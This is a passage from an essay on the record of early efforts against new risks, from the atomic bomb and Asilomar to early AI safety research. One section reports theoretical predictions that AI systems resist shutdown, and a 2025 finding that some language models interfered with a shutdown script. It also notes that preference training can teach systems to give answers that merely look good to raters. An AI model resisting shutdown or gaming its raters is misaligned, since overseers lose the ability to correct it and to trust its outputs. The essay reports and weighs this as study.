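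The letter itself probably contributed little to the making of the bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee to pay for experiments, and by 1941 American scientists had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort during the war. British scientists had reached the opposite conclusion, but the committee's chairman filed their report away without showing it to his colleagues. Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had answered, and convinced several influential Americans that a bomb was feasible. The project grew rapidly after that. Ord credits Szilárd and his friends most for getting the American government involved. But by his own figures, the government spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, which shows how little the first committee achieved. Wellerstein doubted that the date of the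 bomb would have changed much without the letter.

The French paper of April 1939, which Szilárd failed to stop, may have done more to bring about the American bomb than the letter he sent. It led the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government, and Thomson later chaired the committee that wrote the British report.

The critics' charge fits the atomic scientists as a group better than it fits the letter. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew. Germany had started early and had enough industry to build a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. But Ord thinks signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, and he reports estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. He concludes that the scientists had significant foresight and some notable successes, but did not obviously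 do good overall.

The Allies did surprisingly little spying on the German atomic bomb project until after the Normandy landings in 1944. A reliable report in 1942 that Germany had given up might have persuaded somebody to slow the Allied one.

Some of the scientists also foresaw an arms race with the Soviet Union. Bohr interested Roosevelt in bringing the Soviets in as partners, but Churchill rejected the idea. In 1945 Szilárd organised a petition asking the government to give Japan a chance to surrender and to consider the danger of an arms race before using the bomb. That failed too. The scientists' warnings were correct and came years before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but they did not persuade the decision-makers.

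### Asilomar and a danger that never appeared

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some worried that they might create new diseases, for example by making gut bacteria that cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee of leading researchers called for a pause in several kinds of experiment, and in February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that everyone observed the pause and that even companies followed the rules voluntarily.

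Grace also found that the conference was a poor precedent for acting decades ahead. Scientists could already do the experiments that worried them, and one of the organisers, David Baltimore, recalled little discussion of dangers more than five years away. The organisers also didn't have to overcome indifference among leading scientists, because they were leading scientists themselves (three of the five won Nobel prizes).

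The research turned out to be fairly safe. This makes the value of the rules hard to judge, though it doesn't prove that the biologists were wrong to take precautions. Grace imagines that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that safety rules halve the rate. If the organisms cause brief stomach aches, the rules prevent half of the harm, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, the rules delay the disaster by about a month.

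The weakened bacteria that biologists developed for these experiments were also hardier than people believed, so they would have provided less protection than expected. The clearest benefit was to general lab safety, because the rules forced researchers from other fields to learn basic precautions. These researchers had been handling microbes in ways that shocked experienced colleagues. The conference may also have done some harm, since Baltimore thought that concern about engineered weapons had drawn attention away from natural ones, which were probably still more effective.

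### Early AI safety research seen from 2026

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt's colleagues could only guess how relevant current work would be if AI came early. We now know part of the answer. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes a period of speculation before 2000, then mostly theoretical work until about 2014. Researchers then turned increasingly to experiments, because deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, had given them a better idea of what advanced AI might look like.

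The clearest success is learning from human preferences. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula. A person compared about 900 pairs of short clips and chose the better one each time. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the robot.

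OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, also used the method, and developers still use versions of it.

This success has little in common with Szilárd's patent. The researchers could see within hours whether the method worked, it had obvious commercial uses, and it came only about five years before companies needed it. Other academics had also been studying how machines could learn from human judgments. The method doesn't solve the whole problem, because a system can learn to give answers that merely look good to the people who rate them.

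Some theoretical predictions have also held up. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system pursuing almost any goal would tend to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to the goal. Burden also describes a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about a system with a shutdown button. A system that values being shut down too little will resist, one that values it too much will provoke people into pressing the button, and one that is exactly indifferent has a reason to take large risks. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some leading language models had interfered with a script meant to shut them down. This resembles the predicted resistance to shutdown, but the models may simply have put their assigned task first, and their behaviour changed with the wording of the instructions.

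The mathematics behind such predictions has been less useful so far. Much of it describes an ideal agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected value. Language models don't obviously work like this, and Burden points out that people don't either. MIRI spent years on questions such as how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. Its researchers published a substantial answer in 2016, but developers have not adopted it in training their systems.

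Some of the people responsible have acknowledged that their work fell short. Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI, considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. In 2020 MIRI reported that a newer line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought such research very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgment was more about the time available than about whether the theory was right, so the theory's defenders can still believe that MIRI asked the right questions and that AI advanced too quickly for anyone to answer them.

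Critics and defenders also disagree about stories of machines that take instructions too literally. Bostrom imagined a system that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth into a factory. Present systems usually understand what people mean, which critics count against the story. Defenders reply that the danger was always a system that understood people's wishes and had no reason to follow them. Bostrom had already made this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The fact that present systems understand instructions well is therefore weak evidence about whether he was right.

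### Whether the warnings sped up AI

Early concern about AI may have helped create the companies now building it. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build advanced AI safely, and it turned to the dangers only later. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the institute's 2010 conference. Burden thinks the publicity around *Superintelligence* may have contributed to later growth in AI safety research and funding. Elon Musk praised the book and helped found OpenAI the following year. Sam Altman, another founder, had written to him that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Atomic scientists had reasoned similarly about Germany and the bomb.

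Safety funders also supported AI development directly, as when the foundation now called Coefficient Giving granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Training language models on human preferences later made them much easier to sell. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, though this was a convenient belief for the head of OpenAI.

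Defenders of early work on AI safety doubt that it sped up AI progress much. They argue that cheaper computing, plentiful text and commercial competition would have driven progress anyway. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in 2023 that developers would soon have found something like it without him, and that holding it back would have led to more sudden progress later. Many of the people who now test dangerous AI systems or advise governments about them also entered the field because of early concern about the risks.

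A rough calculation shows why it is hard to tell whether early spending on AI safety did more good than harm. Suppose donors spent $50 million before 2017. If invested at 4% instead, that money would have grown to about $80 million over twelve years. Spending it early would have been worthwhile if it made the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 about 8% more useful. But if it also brought dangerous AI forward by a month, the field would lose a month of preparation, worth about $83 million at $1 billion a year. Effects of either size are plausible, and nobody has measured them.

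### Why the record is hard to read

The development of the atomic bomb is one of the best-documented episodes in the history of technology, but scholars still disagree about who mattered. Wellerstein thought Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, was probably the most important person in getting the bomb project started, while Ord lists him among those who blocked its acceleration. If scholars can't agree about the role of the programme's head, they are unlikely to agree about the effect of a single letter or withheld paper.

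Successful prevention leaves little to study. Few computers failed on 1 January 2000, which would have happened whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. This suggests that some of the work was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that others had repaired. Preparations may also go untested, since someone who prepares for ten independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of occurring, has about a 35% chance of seeing none of them.

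It isn't clear whether history makes early action look better or worse than it was. Suppose that 20 out of 100 early efforts succeeded. If people remember half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, they will recall 10 successes and 8 failures, and early action will seem to work more than half the time. But people also remember ignored warnings that came before disasters, and forget dangers that quietly went away. If they remember a tenth of the successes and half of the failures, they will recall 2 successes and 40 failures.

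Researchers also have few early efforts to learn from. A short survey by AI Impacts couldn't settle whether early efforts had failed or people had hardly tried. Even if all six of its promising cases turned out to be failures, that would be weak evidence that early efforts don't work, because an activity that succeeds 39% of the time will still fail six times in a row about one time in twenty.

The move to post-quantum cryptography may eventually provide a clearer case, because thousands of organisations face the same danger and are replacing their encryption at different times. If someone builds a quantum computer that can break the older encryption, researchers can compare organisations that finished early with those that didn't. They will still have to find out whose messages were read, which will be difficult because the people reading them will have strong reasons to hide it.
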